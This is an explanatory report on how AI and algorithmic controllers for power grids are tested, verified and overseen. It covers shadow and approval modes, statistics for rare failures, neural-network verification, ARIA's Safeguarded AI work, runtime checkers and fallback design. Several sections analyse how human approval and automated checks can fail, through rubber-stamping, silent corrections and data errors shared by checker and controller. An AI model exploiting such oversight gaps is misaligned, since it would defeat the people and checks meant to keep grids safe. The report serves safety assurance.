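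The strongest example of daily use comes from California's system operator, CAISO, where language-model agents help review requests to take equipment out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that each night the agents analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. People then review the results and make the final decisions. The paper's author, Khuhro, works for OATI, the company that built the system, and gives its speed but not how many problems it misses. If the agents found nothing wrong with 490 of 500 requests, but 1% of those contained a conflict, they would miss about five conflicts a night. CAISO could estimate the actual number by having people review a random sample of the requests the agents passed, without seeing the agents' results.

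### Shadow mode and the Volta programme

In shadow mode, the algorithm receives live data and has to decide by the same deadlines as the operators. This exposes problems that don't appear in clean historical data, such as late measurements, a lost connection or a grid model that nobody updated after maintenance. The system operator can measure how often the algorithm decides in time, use a simulator to estimate what its decisions would have done, and compare them with what the operators did.

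The operators on shift shouldn't see the algorithm's decisions during this test. If they do, they may follow or deliberately avoid them, and the test no longer compares two independent judgments. Developers should also leave the algorithm unchanged. If they correct it every Friday, a six-month record covers about 26 different algorithms, each tested for no more than a week.

Like advice mode, shadow mode can't show how the algorithm deals with the results of its own actions. At 14:05 it may choose to open the third route for lines A and B, but the operators cut wind output instead. At 14:10 it receives a grid that the operators have already secured. A partial remedy is to start a simulated copy of the grid at 14:05, apply the algorithm's decision there, and let it manage that copy for several hours using the real weather and demand. The copy becomes less reliable over time, because power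 plants and neighbouring system operators would have responded differently to a different grid.

Britain's Volta programme is a chance to do this well. NESO staff schedule generating units from the day ahead to four hours ahead, in a largely manual process with 47 steps. NESO's *Volta* (2025), the registration document for a £1 million project with Faculty AI, describes a planned prototype that recommends schedules and explains them, using fixed historical data. NESO expected the project to move the technology from early research to laboratory scale, which is several stages short of control-room use.

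Ahmadi's *Volta programme*, a presentation of the roadmap as it stood in 2025, puts shadow mode for the scheduling adviser and a real-time prediction tool in the second half of 2026, and a shadow-mode test of the whole system later. Predictions are fairly easy to assess because the actual figure arrives soon afterwards, but schedules are harder because nobody can observe what a different schedule would have cost.

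The registration document's success criteria don't solve this. They require the prototype to produce recommendations and explanations, let users change the settings and come with documentation, but they don't require the recommendations to be good. NESO planned to use the project to identify measures for judging schedules, and wrote that it had no clear method yet for calculating the financial benefit. It should set those measures, and a pass mark, before shadow mode starts. Otherwise it will be tempting to choose whichever measure makes the results look best.

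### Why agreement with operators is a poor measure

The easiest number to get from shadow mode is how often the algorithm agrees with the operators. This rate can be very misleading, because most of the time the right decision is to do nothing. Suppose the operators act in nine of a day's 288 five-minute periods. An algorithm that never acts would agree with them 97% of the time. But in the 764 simulated weeks, doing nothing kept the grid running in only one week out of five.

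Counting only the periods in which somebody acts is better, but several actions may be equally good. Groeneveld and colleagues point out that quite different switching plans can score the same on all four of their measures. Differences are even more likely in a long procedure. If two experienced people would make the same choice at 98% of Volta's 47 steps, independently at each step, they would agree on all 47 only 39% of the time, so an algorithm that disagrees with one of them in most cases may be no worse than a colleague.

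Operators can also be wrong, and an algorithm that copies them will repeat their mistakes. In April 2025, an algorithm that connected the same lines as the Spanish operators did would have made the overvoltage worse and scored 100% for agreement. This risk is greatest when developers train the algorithm on past decisions. NESO's *VoltaVisor* project, for example, aimed to produce quick voltage advice partly from common patterns in engineers' past advice. Agreement with those engineers would mainly show that the software had learned the patterns. It would be little evidence that the advice was right, or that it would still be right on a grid with many more batteries.

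### Sorting the disagreements

The disagreements carry most of the information, so each one deserves a simulation of both actions. The simulator starts from the state of the grid at the time of the decision and checks line loading, voltage and N-1 security after each action. Engineers then sort the results. This invented example covers 10,000 decisions in shadow mode, of which 9,600 matched what the operators did:

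| Result of the simulation | Cases | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions are secure, at similar cost | 240 | Treat them as equally good |
| Both are secure, and the algorithm's is cheaper | 70 | Count the saving |
| Both are secure, and the operators' is cheaper | 48 | Count the loss and look for a pattern |
| Only the algorithm's action is secure | 12 | Ask the operators what they knew |
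| Only the operators' action is secure | 6 | Treat as a failure and find the cause |
| Neither action is secure | 4 | Look for a better action or more margin |
| The simulator can't settle it | 20 | Have experts review both actions |

The agreement rate is 96%, but the six cases in which only the operators' action was secure matter far more. If all six happened when a neighbouring control room had a line out for repair, the algorithm probably lacks data about neighbours' plans. The system operator can supply the data or not let the algorithm control the grid in those situations. If the six cases had unrelated causes, that would be more worrying, because there are probably other causes that the test didn't reveal.

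Comparing the 12 cases with the six doesn't show that the algorithm is safer. The operators may have known something that wasn't in the simulator, such as a promise from a power station's staff to reduce output in ten minutes. A simple count also treats overloading a line by 1% for five minutes the same as an action that could black out a city, which is much more serious.

The 9,600 agreements also need checking by simulation, because the algorithm and the operators may miss the same problems. If only 0.5% of those decisions were insecure, there would be 48 of them, eight times as many as the six failures in the table. A computer can run these simulations overnight.

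The simulator used to test the algorithm's decisions should be more complete than the one the algorithm uses to make them. Otherwise both contain the same errors, and the algorithm will seem right even when those errors make it wrong. Groeneveld and colleagues warn that their calculation, which covers only the heating of lines, doesn't prove that a plan is safe for voltage, stability or protection. An algorithm that plans with that kind of calculation needs to be tested in a simulator that includes all three.

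When experts review the cases that the simulator can't settle, they should see the operator's action and the algorithm's without knowing which came from the algorithm. They should also record their reasons, because a disagreement caused by missing information requires better data, while one about how much risk to accept requires a decision by management.

A good result applies only to the conditions that occurred during the test, and ruling out rare failures takes far more cases than most system operators will collect.

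### What approval mode adds, and what its records hide

In approval mode, the algorithm's actions affect the real grid for the first time. Engineers can see whether the breakers operated as commanded, whether the flows changed as predicted and whether the algorithm can handle the grid conditions its actions create. They can also record how often operators reject a proposal and why.

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of safety, because operators may accept proposals out of habit. After 200 good proposals, an operator has little reason to spend two minutes checking the next one. The pressure to accept without checking is worst in an emergency. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives 1,000 alarms an hour as a problem AI could help with. That rate leaves an operator 3.6 seconds per alarm. The paper also shows an alarm tool in which the operator answers yes or no to suggestions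 such as changing generation. The tool may well be the best help available in an emergency, but a "yes" given under those conditions doesn't mean the operator evaluated the suggestion.

The time between proposal and acceptance gives some indication of whether the operator reviewed the proposal. If an operator accepts a sequence of six switching actions after two seconds, the system operator shouldn't count the acceptance as a review. A longer delay doesn't prove that the operator was checking, because they may have been on the phone.

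Silent corrections are harder to find. An operator might accept a proposal to cut 130 MW of wind, then cut another 20 MW ten minutes later because they know from experience that the forecast is too low. Or they might wait to accept a proposal until a line has returned to service, because it would be unsafe without that line. In both cases the log shows an accepted proposal and a secure grid, so anyone judging the algorithm by the log will credit it with the operator's work.

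Suppose an algorithm makes 500 proposals. Operators reject ten unsafe ones and accept the other 490, and no limit is broken. But in 15 of the accepted cases, the grid stayed within limits only because an operator also changed something else. If the algorithm had acted alone, 25 proposals, or 5%, would have broken a limit. Someone who counted only the rejections would put the share at 2% and conclude that operators had caught every unsafe proposal.

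To find those 15 cases, the system operator has to record everything operators do for perhaps half an hour before and after each approval, including calls to power plants. It can then simulate the same period with the algorithm's action carried out when it was proposed and the operators' related actions removed. Some of the recorded actions will have had nothing to do with the proposal, so engineers need to ask the operators which ones were related soon after the shift, while they still remember. It helps to explain that the questions are a test of the algorithm, because operators who think they are being tested themselves have a good reason to leave out the small corrections.

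## Showing safety in events too rare to test

Even a test that catches every silent correction covers mostly ordinary days, and an algorithm can do very well on those without being safe. Suppose a grid spends one hour in ten years in a condition that could lead to a blackout. An algorithm that decides every five minutes makes about 1,050,000 decisions in those ten years, only 12 of them in the dangerous hour. If it gets those 12 wrong and the rest right, its success rate is 99.999%. An algorithm that never endangers the grid but wastes a little money 1,000 times in the same period would score lower, at 99.9%.

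Ordinary operation gives an algorithm little exposure to severe events, so its record of handling one failure at a time is weak evidence of how it would handle a cascade like the one in Spain in April 2025.

### The rule of three

How long would an algorithm have to run without a harmful action before the record proved much? Suppose each decision has the same chance *p* of being harmful, and that the decisions are independent. The chance that *n* decisions in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

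(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a system with no failures in *n* independent trials has a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a system with a failure rate above this bound would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the trials without a failure. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system is safe.

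Showing that an algorithm takes fewer than one harmful action per 100,000 decisions requires about 300,000 decisions with no harmful action. At one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, the test would take 2.9 years. A single harmful action during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 decisions, or 4.5 years.

Even a test with no harmful actions would be only modest evidence of safety, because an algorithm that makes 105,000 decisions a year could still take about one harmful action a year. Blackouts are much harder to test for, since showing that they would happen less than once in 50 years would take 150 years without one.

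Running many copies of a controller at once helps less than it seems to. Fifty identical controllers in fifty areas accumulate 150 controller-years in three years. If none fails, that record shows a failure rate below one per 50 controller-years, which could still mean about one failure a year across all fifty. It is also weak evidence about the risk of a blackout in which all fifty fail for the same reason.

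Operators can't offer statistical proof of this kind either, since no control room has 150 years of comparable records. That is a fair argument against demanding it only from algorithms. However, operators on different shifts tend to make different mistakes, while an algorithm will repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions occur.

### Dependent decisions and new software

Decisions five minutes apart aren't independent, because the grid at 14:05 is nearly the same as at 14:00. If the algorithm is right at 14:00, it will probably be right at 14:05, so the second decision adds little evidence.

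Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe this with two numbers: the overall chance that a run fails, and the chance that a run fails if the one before it failed. Call the second number Λ. If failures cluster, Λ is much higher than the overall failure rate, and a simple calculation shows that the rule of three becomes roughly

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − Λ))

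If Λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the test needs ten times as many decisions, which lengthens it from 2.9 years to 28.5. A system operator can't easily measure Λ from a clean record, because it contains no failures to show whether they cluster.

Software updates weaken this evidence, just as they weaken a shadow-mode record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about self-driving cars. If developers update a grid algorithm every three months, no version makes more than about 26,000 decisions, so the best available bound is one harmful action in 8,800 decisions.

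Freezing the software for three years would solve this in theory, but it would leave known faults in place, and the grid would still change. Zhao and colleagues treat both major updates and moves to new conditions as changes in the failure rate. For a grid, new conditions might mean another gigawatt of rooftop solar.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

Engineers can create dangerous conditions in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur. To build a stress scenario, they might start with the grid as it was on the morning of 28 April 2025, then vary the demand, the power stations in service and the voltages at which relays disconnect those stations.

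Suppose an algorithm handles 1,000 such scenarios, drawn at random from a realistic range, without failing. By the rule of three, it fails in at most 0.3% of scenarios in that range. If a morning like that occurs once in 20 years, failures from this cause should occur less than once in about 6,700 years.

That result is far stronger than any live test could give, but it covers only that kind of morning. It also depends on drawing the scenarios at random. If engineers pick 1,000 scenarios by hand, or use software to search for the most damaging ones, any failure they find is valuable, but finding none doesn't give them a failure rate.

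Importance sampling extends this idea to a whole range of conditions. The engineers make rare events more common in the simulator, then give each result a weight that corrects for the change:

weight = real probability of the scenario ÷ probability used in the simulator

Suppose two important lines each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a given scenario, independently of each other. Both fail in one scenario in a million, and the algorithm mishandles a fifth of those cases. An ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to find one failure. So the engineers raise each line's chance of failing to 10%. In 100,000 runs, both lines now fail about 1,000 times, and the algorithm fails in about 200. Each of these failures gets a weight of (0.001 ÷ 0.1)², or 0.0001. The estimated failure rate is

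200 × 0.0001 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0000002

or one in five million, from a fiftieth of the work.

Importance sampling can mislead because somebody has to estimate the "real probability". If both lines cross the same forest, one storm can take out both. If the chance of losing both together is actually one in 10,000, the algorithm's failure rate is one in 50,000, a hundred times the estimate, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal the error. Importance sampling is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of an algorithm than for estimating how often a blackout will occur, because a mistake in the probabilities affects both versions.

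### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually have some evidence about an algorithm before it runs on live data, for example from a design review, simulator tests or use of a similar system elsewhere. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with test results. But the usual method requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Zhao and colleagues warn that people then choose a convenient distribution, which adds unchecked assumptions. When a test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the result.

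Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The assessor states a target failure rate ε and a confidence θ that the system already meets it. Many different distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. After *n* trials without failure, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

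where *p* is larger than ε. The formula assumes that if the system meets the target it only just does so, and that if it doesn't, its failure rate is barely above *p*, where a test would have most trouble detecting it.

The table applies this to the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one action in 100,000 is harmful. The target ε is one in a million.

| Confidence before the test that the algorithm meets the target | Clean decisions needed | Time at one every five minutes |
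|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 3.1 years |
| 80% | 173,000 | 1.6 years |
| 90% | 83,000 | 9 to 10 months |

Good prior evidence can cut the test by more than two-thirds, while weak evidence saves nothing compared with the rule of three. (The comparison is loose, because here the 95% really is a degree of belief that the claim is true.)

Even with strong prior evidence, it would take decades of operation to show that an algorithm rarely causes blackouts. Suppose the assessor starts out 90% sure that the algorithm would cause less than one blackout in 500 years. Reaching 95% confidence that it would cause less than one in 50 years would still take about 41 years of operation without one. In practice, nearly all of the confidence has to come from the prior evidence.

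A regulator should therefore ask where a figure such as 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks, and finding what share of them later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. There are few such systems for AI on power grids. Zhao and colleagues also suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

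Zhao and colleagues caution against judging safety by extrapolating a decline in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars. The equivalent on a grid would be a decline in how often operators reject the algorithm's proposals. Rejections may fall because the algorithm is improving or because operators have stopped checking.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that count a system's safe record from before an update, provided there are grounds to believe the update was an improvement. It also describes a way to limit exposure at first and increase it as evidence of safe operation builds up. Both ideas would suit a grid, though they come from research on vehicles.

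### How to prove a limit on a neural network's output

Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof that covers every input in a stated range. This is possible for a neural network because each of its parts does simple arithmetic. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof is difficult because a network has many neurons.

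Take an invented network with two neurons that predicts the loading of a line. Its input *x* is demand as a share of its maximum, anywhere from 0.6 to 1:

- neuron A = the larger of 0 and 2x − 1.5
- neuron B = the larger of 0 and x − 0.5
- predicted loading = 0.9 + A − B

The quickest way to check whether the predicted loading can ever exceed 1, or 100%, is to bound each neuron separately. A lies between 0 and 0.5, and B between 0.1 and 0.5, so the loading is at most 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.3. This doesn't rule out a prediction above 1, but the bound is far too high because it combines A's value at full demand with B's value at low demand, and the two can't occur together.

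A method called CROWN keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Over this range, A never rises above the straight line 1.25x − 0.75, and B is exactly x − 0.5. The loading is therefore at most

0.9 + (1.25x − 0.75) − (x − 0.5) = 0.65 + 0.25x

which is 0.9 at full demand. That proves that the network never predicts a loading above 90%, whatever the demand in the range, and it took one line of algebra instead of thousands of tests.

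In larger networks, the straight lines leave gaps that add up from layer to layer, so the bound may again be too high. The software can then use branch and bound, which splits the problem in two at the point where a neuron switches on and bounds each part separately. Splitting at 30 neurons can produce over a billion parts. *E-Globe* (2026) gives this exponential growth as the reason exact methods scale poorly, and proposes ways to settle a case without checking every part.

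### What researchers have proved about power flow

Most of this work concerns optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that keep voltages and line flows within limits. A trained neural network can predict the answer much faster than a conventional program can calculate it. But *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) notes that such methods generally don't guarantee that their answers stay within the limits.

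The proofs have advanced along with the software. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), the first work of this kind on power systems, verified neural networks that classify grid states as safe or unsafe, using grids with 9 and 162 connection points. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) showed how to find the exact worst violation of generator and line limits under simplified power-flow equations.

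Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, went up to 793 connection points and used the full equations. They ran a CROWN calculation during training and penalised the network for its worst possible violations as well as those in the training examples. Afterwards they used a more thorough version to certify a ceiling, a violation that no input in the range can exceed. The table shows voltage violations for the networks that predict the voltage at every point, as a percentage of nominal voltage:

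| Connection points | Largest violation in 5,000 test cases | Certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 13% |
| 118 | 2% | 38% |
| 300 | 8% | 37% |
| 793 | 5% | 35% |

The true worst case lies between the two columns. On the smallest grid, the test cases showed no violation, but the proof can't rule out one of 13%. On the largest, the proof can't rule out a violation of 35% of nominal voltage. That would be 140 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt line, which no system operator could accept. Without the special training, the figure for that grid was 5,300%, which has no practical meaning. The method has improved greatly, but the result still falls well short of a proof of safety. Giraud and colleagues did prove that the network for the 57-point grid never breaks a line limit.

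In the same study, narrowing the range of demand shrank nearly all the certified violations almost to zero for a different design, in which the network outputs only generator settings. But the proof then covers fewer hours of the year.

What does such a proof assume about the grid?

- Demand at each point stays between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. A sunny spring day on which rooftop panels cut the demand on the transmission grid to half of nominal is outside the proof.
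- The grid matches one fixed model. If a line fails or somebody splits a substation, the equations change, so a proof of N-1 security for 1,000 components would have to cover 1,000 more versions of the grid.
- The grid is in a steady state. The proof doesn't cover oscillations, relays or the way one disconnection leads to another.

The certified limits apply to the voltages the network predicts, which can differ from the grid's real voltages. On the 793-point grid, the power demand implied by the predicted voltages matched real demand at individual points to only about 85% on average, though the total for the whole grid was within about 1.5%. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) bounds the gap between a network's predictions and the true power flow equations, on grids with 14 to 200 connection points.

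Proofs about the seconds after a fault are at an even earlier stage. *Power System CBFs* (2026) cites a method that computes bounds containing every path the grid could take after a disturbance, demonstrated on a grid with 30 connection points. It also finds that two learned controllers for frequency and stability have no guarantee for the full grid model. The Iberian collapse took 24 seconds from the first disconnection, so it happened on the timescale where proofs are still this limited.

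The verification software can also be wrong. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eight of 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, which Giraud and colleagues also use, had one such case and solved 3,164. Rounding can also cause errors, because many methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round every number. The competition's power-grid problem tested only whether a neural network's answers stay close to the limits on power balance, line flows, generators and voltage when demand changes slightly from a single known case.

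### The case for proof before deployment

David Dalrymple, a researcher who designed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, thinks algorithms should not control a grid without mathematical guarantees. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) describes three problems with testing. First, tests cover only a tiny fraction of the situations that could occur, which include a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. Second, fixing the faults that tests find can cause new ones. For example, a rule that stops an algorithm from shutting down a power station when demand is high might also block an emergency shutdown. Third, testing can't show how a system will behave in all conditions.

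Dalrymple's proposal works in this order:

1. Engineers, helped by AI, write the safety requirements and the physics of the grid as mathematics.
2. An AI system produces a controller for that grid, with a proof that it keeps to the requirements.
3. A separate program checks the proof, and nobody deploys the controller unless it passes.
4. While the controller runs, monitoring checks that the real grid still fits the mathematical model.

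The plan's strength is step 3, because checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one can be extremely hard, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple compares the standard with nuclear power, where requirements often call for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure a year. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 30,000 years without a dangerous failure, so some reasoning from the design is unavoidable.

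Testing can give a limited quantitative guarantee. By the rule of three, if an algorithm passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. But this bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and blackouts tend to come from other conditions.

### SAGEflex and ARIA's change of direction

SAGEflex was an attempt to apply this plan to power grids. The ARIA-funded project ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page. One control centre cannot individually instruct millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, so the team wanted to coordinate them by giving each device its own learning agent. Project leader Thomas Morstyn called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" in the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address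 lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*.

The main published result is the training method in *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), which simulated 1,000 batteries, heat pumps and generators on a distribution grid with 123 connection points. Each device has a small neural network that uses only local information, such as the voltage at the house and the price of electricity, and doesn't communicate with the others. During training, the method uses a full power-flow calculation to find which voltage limits the devices break together, then adjusts every network to reduce the violations. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation.

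On one test day, the largest voltage violation fell from 3.6% of nominal voltage to just under 1%, while the cost of running the devices rose 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. That is a substantial improvement, but it isn't a guarantee, because the voltage still broke the limit and a larger violation could still occur on another day. All 31 test days were in January, when rooftop solar raises the voltage least.

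Each network has only 16 neurons in its hidden layer, so bounding one device's output is easy. A proof would still be difficult because the voltage depends on all 1,000 devices at once, which means 16,000 neurons joined by the power-flow equations. The other key output that PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists is a study, also using reinforcement learning, of AI data centres that adjust their power use to support frequency. The project has produced good test problems and faster training, but the listed outputs don't include a verified controller.

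ARIA has since turned away from this kind of application. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that the agency had stopped a planned £18 million machine-learning strand because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon do much of that work anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then moved the main focus of its applications strand, which included SAGEflex, to cybersecurity. It dropped the strand's planned second round of funding for physical systems such as grids and let the existing projects run to their end, though it considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. In November 2026, ARIA's only open funding was for cybersecurity.

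ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change and considered the need for verified software more urgent. It didn't say that proofs for power grids had failed. Grids may still benefit indirectly, since Dalrymple's leading example in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. But the programme ends in 2027, and energy is now one of its possible later uses, so a system operator shouldn't plan a handover around getting a verified grid controller from it.

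### When the proof is right and the model is wrong

The main objection to Dalrymple's plan is that a proof is only as good as the mathematics written in step 1. Ammann, who now directs the programme, accepts much of this in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must examine these carefully. The thesis also says that finding a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. It suggests training a second network to supply a certificate, such as a function that works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the function's value always falls, the grid must settle. Checking that the value always falls is much easier than finding the function.

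Relay settings like those in Spain could make a valid proof fail to hold on the real grid, just as they could make a simulation inaccurate. Suppose engineers had proved that a controller always kept the voltage below 420 kilovolts, assuming that no plant disconnects below that level. Even if the proof had no errors, the transformer near Granada would still have disconnected at just under 418 kilovolts.

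The specification can also be wrong. A controller required to keep every line within its limits could do so by cutting off power to a town, unless the specification also forbids this.

The reply from both Dalrymple and Ammann is that live monitoring can detect when the grid no longer fits the model. How good a reply this is depends on the assumption:

| Assumption | Can monitoring check it in time? |
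|---|---|
| Demand is within the range of the proof | Yes, where there are good measurements |
| Lines and switches match the model | Mostly, by comparing measured flows with predicted ones |
| Relays act only at the official thresholds | No, because a wrong setting stays hidden until the relay acts |
| The specification includes everything that matters | No |

Monitoring also doesn't make the grid safe in the hours when the proof's assumptions don't hold. If they hold 99% of the time, the other 1% is still 88 hours a year, and dangerous conditions are more likely in those hours than in the rest.

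When relay settings are hidden, a system operator would do better to have the relays tested at the power stations, or to prove the result under a more pessimistic assumption, such as that any plant might disconnect above 415 kilovolts. That assumption would have covered the Granada transformer. However, the controller would then have to keep the voltage lower every day, which may mean paying more power stations to absorb reactive power.

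## Limits, fallback and attack

Neither tests nor proofs cover every condition, so a system operator also needs protection while the algorithm is running, in case it makes a bad decision, loses its connection or comes under an attacker's control.

### Checking each action before it happens

A runtime check is a separate program that tests each action just before it reaches the grid. In the example of lines A and B, wind farms have cut their output by 130 MW. Each line carries 495 MW, and B would be at 99% of its limit if A failed. The algorithm predicts that the wind will drop and proposes restoring 60 MW of that output.

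1. The algorithm sends its proposal to the checker. It has no direct connection to the wind farms.
2. The checker consults a fixed list of what the algorithm may control and by how much.
3. It adds the 60 MW to the latest picture of the grid and calculates the power flows. Each line would carry 525 MW, which is well within its limit.
4. It repeats the calculation with each major component out of service. Without A, line B would carry 1,050 MW, or 105% of its limit.
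5. It blocks the action, records the reason and starts the fallback, which in this case keeps the existing cut in place.

If the action had passed, the checker would have sent the order and then compared the measured flows with its prediction. A large difference suggests that the grid model or a measurement is wrong, so the checker should block further actions until somebody finds the cause.

If each calculation takes 5 milliseconds, checking the loss of each of 1,000 components takes 5 seconds on one processor and half a second on ten. That is fast enough for managing congestion. A controller that acts every two seconds may need to check a shorter list of nearby components, and run the full list every few minutes.

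The checker should be conventional software. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that covers using non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, but agencies from five countries wrote it mainly about language-model agents in office IT. For a grid, an ordinary power-flow calculation is better because it gives the same answer for the same inputs and engineers can test it thoroughly.

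The checker should allow actions that reduce a violation without creating or worsening another, and alert the operator to any violation that remains. If losing A would load B to 112% of its limit, and the algorithm proposes an action that lowers this to 104%, a rule that blocks any action leaving a violation would keep it at 112%.

The checker must also detect when the algorithm does nothing. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in truly new conditions an AI system may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. Blocking bad proposals doesn't help when the algorithm makes none. The checker should therefore test the grid's current state, perhaps once a minute, and start the fallback if a violation lasts too long.

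### When the check makes the same mistake

If the checker and the algorithm use the same faulty data, both can approve an unsafe action. Suppose the meter on line A shows 435 MW when the line is carrying 495 MW. Both programs calculate that restoring 60 MW of wind would leave line B at 99% if A failed, when the true figure is 105%.

State estimation may catch this error, because the meter at the other end of the line still shows 495 MW. Errors in the grid model can be harder to find. If engineers lowered B's limit to 900 MW after finding a damaged joint, but nobody updated the database, both programs will keep using 1,000 MW. Comparing predicted and actual flows afterwards won't reveal the mistake, because they will match.

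Shared errors can easily matter more than the quality of the check. Imagine that one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and the checker misses 1% of those. If its misses have nothing to do with the algorithm's mistakes, one action in 100,000 is unsafe. But if 10% of the unsafe proposals come from data that also misleads the checker, the rate is

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about 11 in 100,000. Making the checker ten times better at catching the other mistakes would lower this by only 7%. Halving the share of errors that mislead both programs would lower it by 45%.

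The checker should therefore use some measurements that the algorithm doesn't, and a grid model that a different team maintains. This costs more, and the two models will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong. Because the check is a steady-state calculation, it also can't reveal oscillations, wrongly set relays or a neighbour's plan to take a line out of service.

### Choosing a fallback

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises owners of critical infrastructure to have AI-enabled systems revert to traditional automation or manual control when they fail. It also recommends setting thresholds for this switch but gives no figures. NIST, the US standards institute, may provide more specific guidance. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a planned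 NIST profile that will cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and systems that lose functions gradually instead of all at once.

The main choices are to hold the last setting, revert to fixed rules or call the operator. Each can be dangerous in some conditions.

**Holding the last setting** avoids sudden changes. On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers cut the communications of more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, the distribution companies lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating. That was a good result that day, but it could be a bad one on a windy afternoon with an overloaded line, because nobody could reduce the farms' output remotely.

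Some settings can't be held indefinitely. For example, a battery that is charging to relieve a line will eventually be full. The last setting may also be the one that caused the trouble, so the equipment should store the last setting that passed the check.

**Fixed rules** keep responding to the grid, but switching to them can cut output suddenly. If an area is producing 200 MW, and the algorithm would cut 30 MW but the fallback rule cuts half of all output, switching to the rule removes another 70 MW. If a communications failure sends 20 such areas into fallback together, the grid loses 1,400 MW. That is more than the sudden loss of 1,320 MW that Britain's grid can survive without frequency leaving its legal limits, according to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* (2026). Areas should therefore switch to fixed rules gradually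 and at different times.

**Calling the operator** works when there is time. In December 2025, attackers also shut down a steam turbine at a smaller Polish heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) attributes the short outage to the operators' quick response, and customers didn't lose their heating.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the problem to a person. This usually makes sense in an office, where stopping does little harm. On a grid, power flows keep changing after the algorithm stops. In Spain, the last stage of the collapse took 24 seconds, which was too short to explain the situation to anyone. One fault may also send the same operator problems from 20 areas, and spending two minutes on each would take 40 minutes. The operator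 also needs practice to be ready to take back control.

A combination is usually safer than any one of these. For a controller that relieves congestion, the equipment could hold its last checked setting for two minutes, then move to fixed rules over the next five. The operator would get an alert at the start and could choose a better response at any point. If a line would overload dangerously within those two minutes, the rules should take over sooner.

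The fallback also has to work without the control centre. Each site needs its own stored rules and a timer that activates them when valid orders stop arriving. Software in a distant control room couldn't have adjusted the Polish farms after they lost their connection.

### Limiting the size and speed of actions

A system operator can extend the idea of N-1 security to controllers by limiting each controller's authority so that the grid would survive that controller's worst possible action.

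The limit has to apply to the whole change in power, so a 20 MW battery that can switch from discharging to charging counts as 40 MW. The limit should be well below the largest change the grid can withstand, because a large power station might fail at the same time.

The limit should also cover everything that can fail together. Help Net Security reports that a fairly small number of optimisation companies and manufacturers' cloud platforms control Britain's grid batteries, and that several each dispatch hundreds of megawatts. If three such platforms each had a 500 MW limit but used the same cloud service, a failure of that service could affect 1,500 MW.

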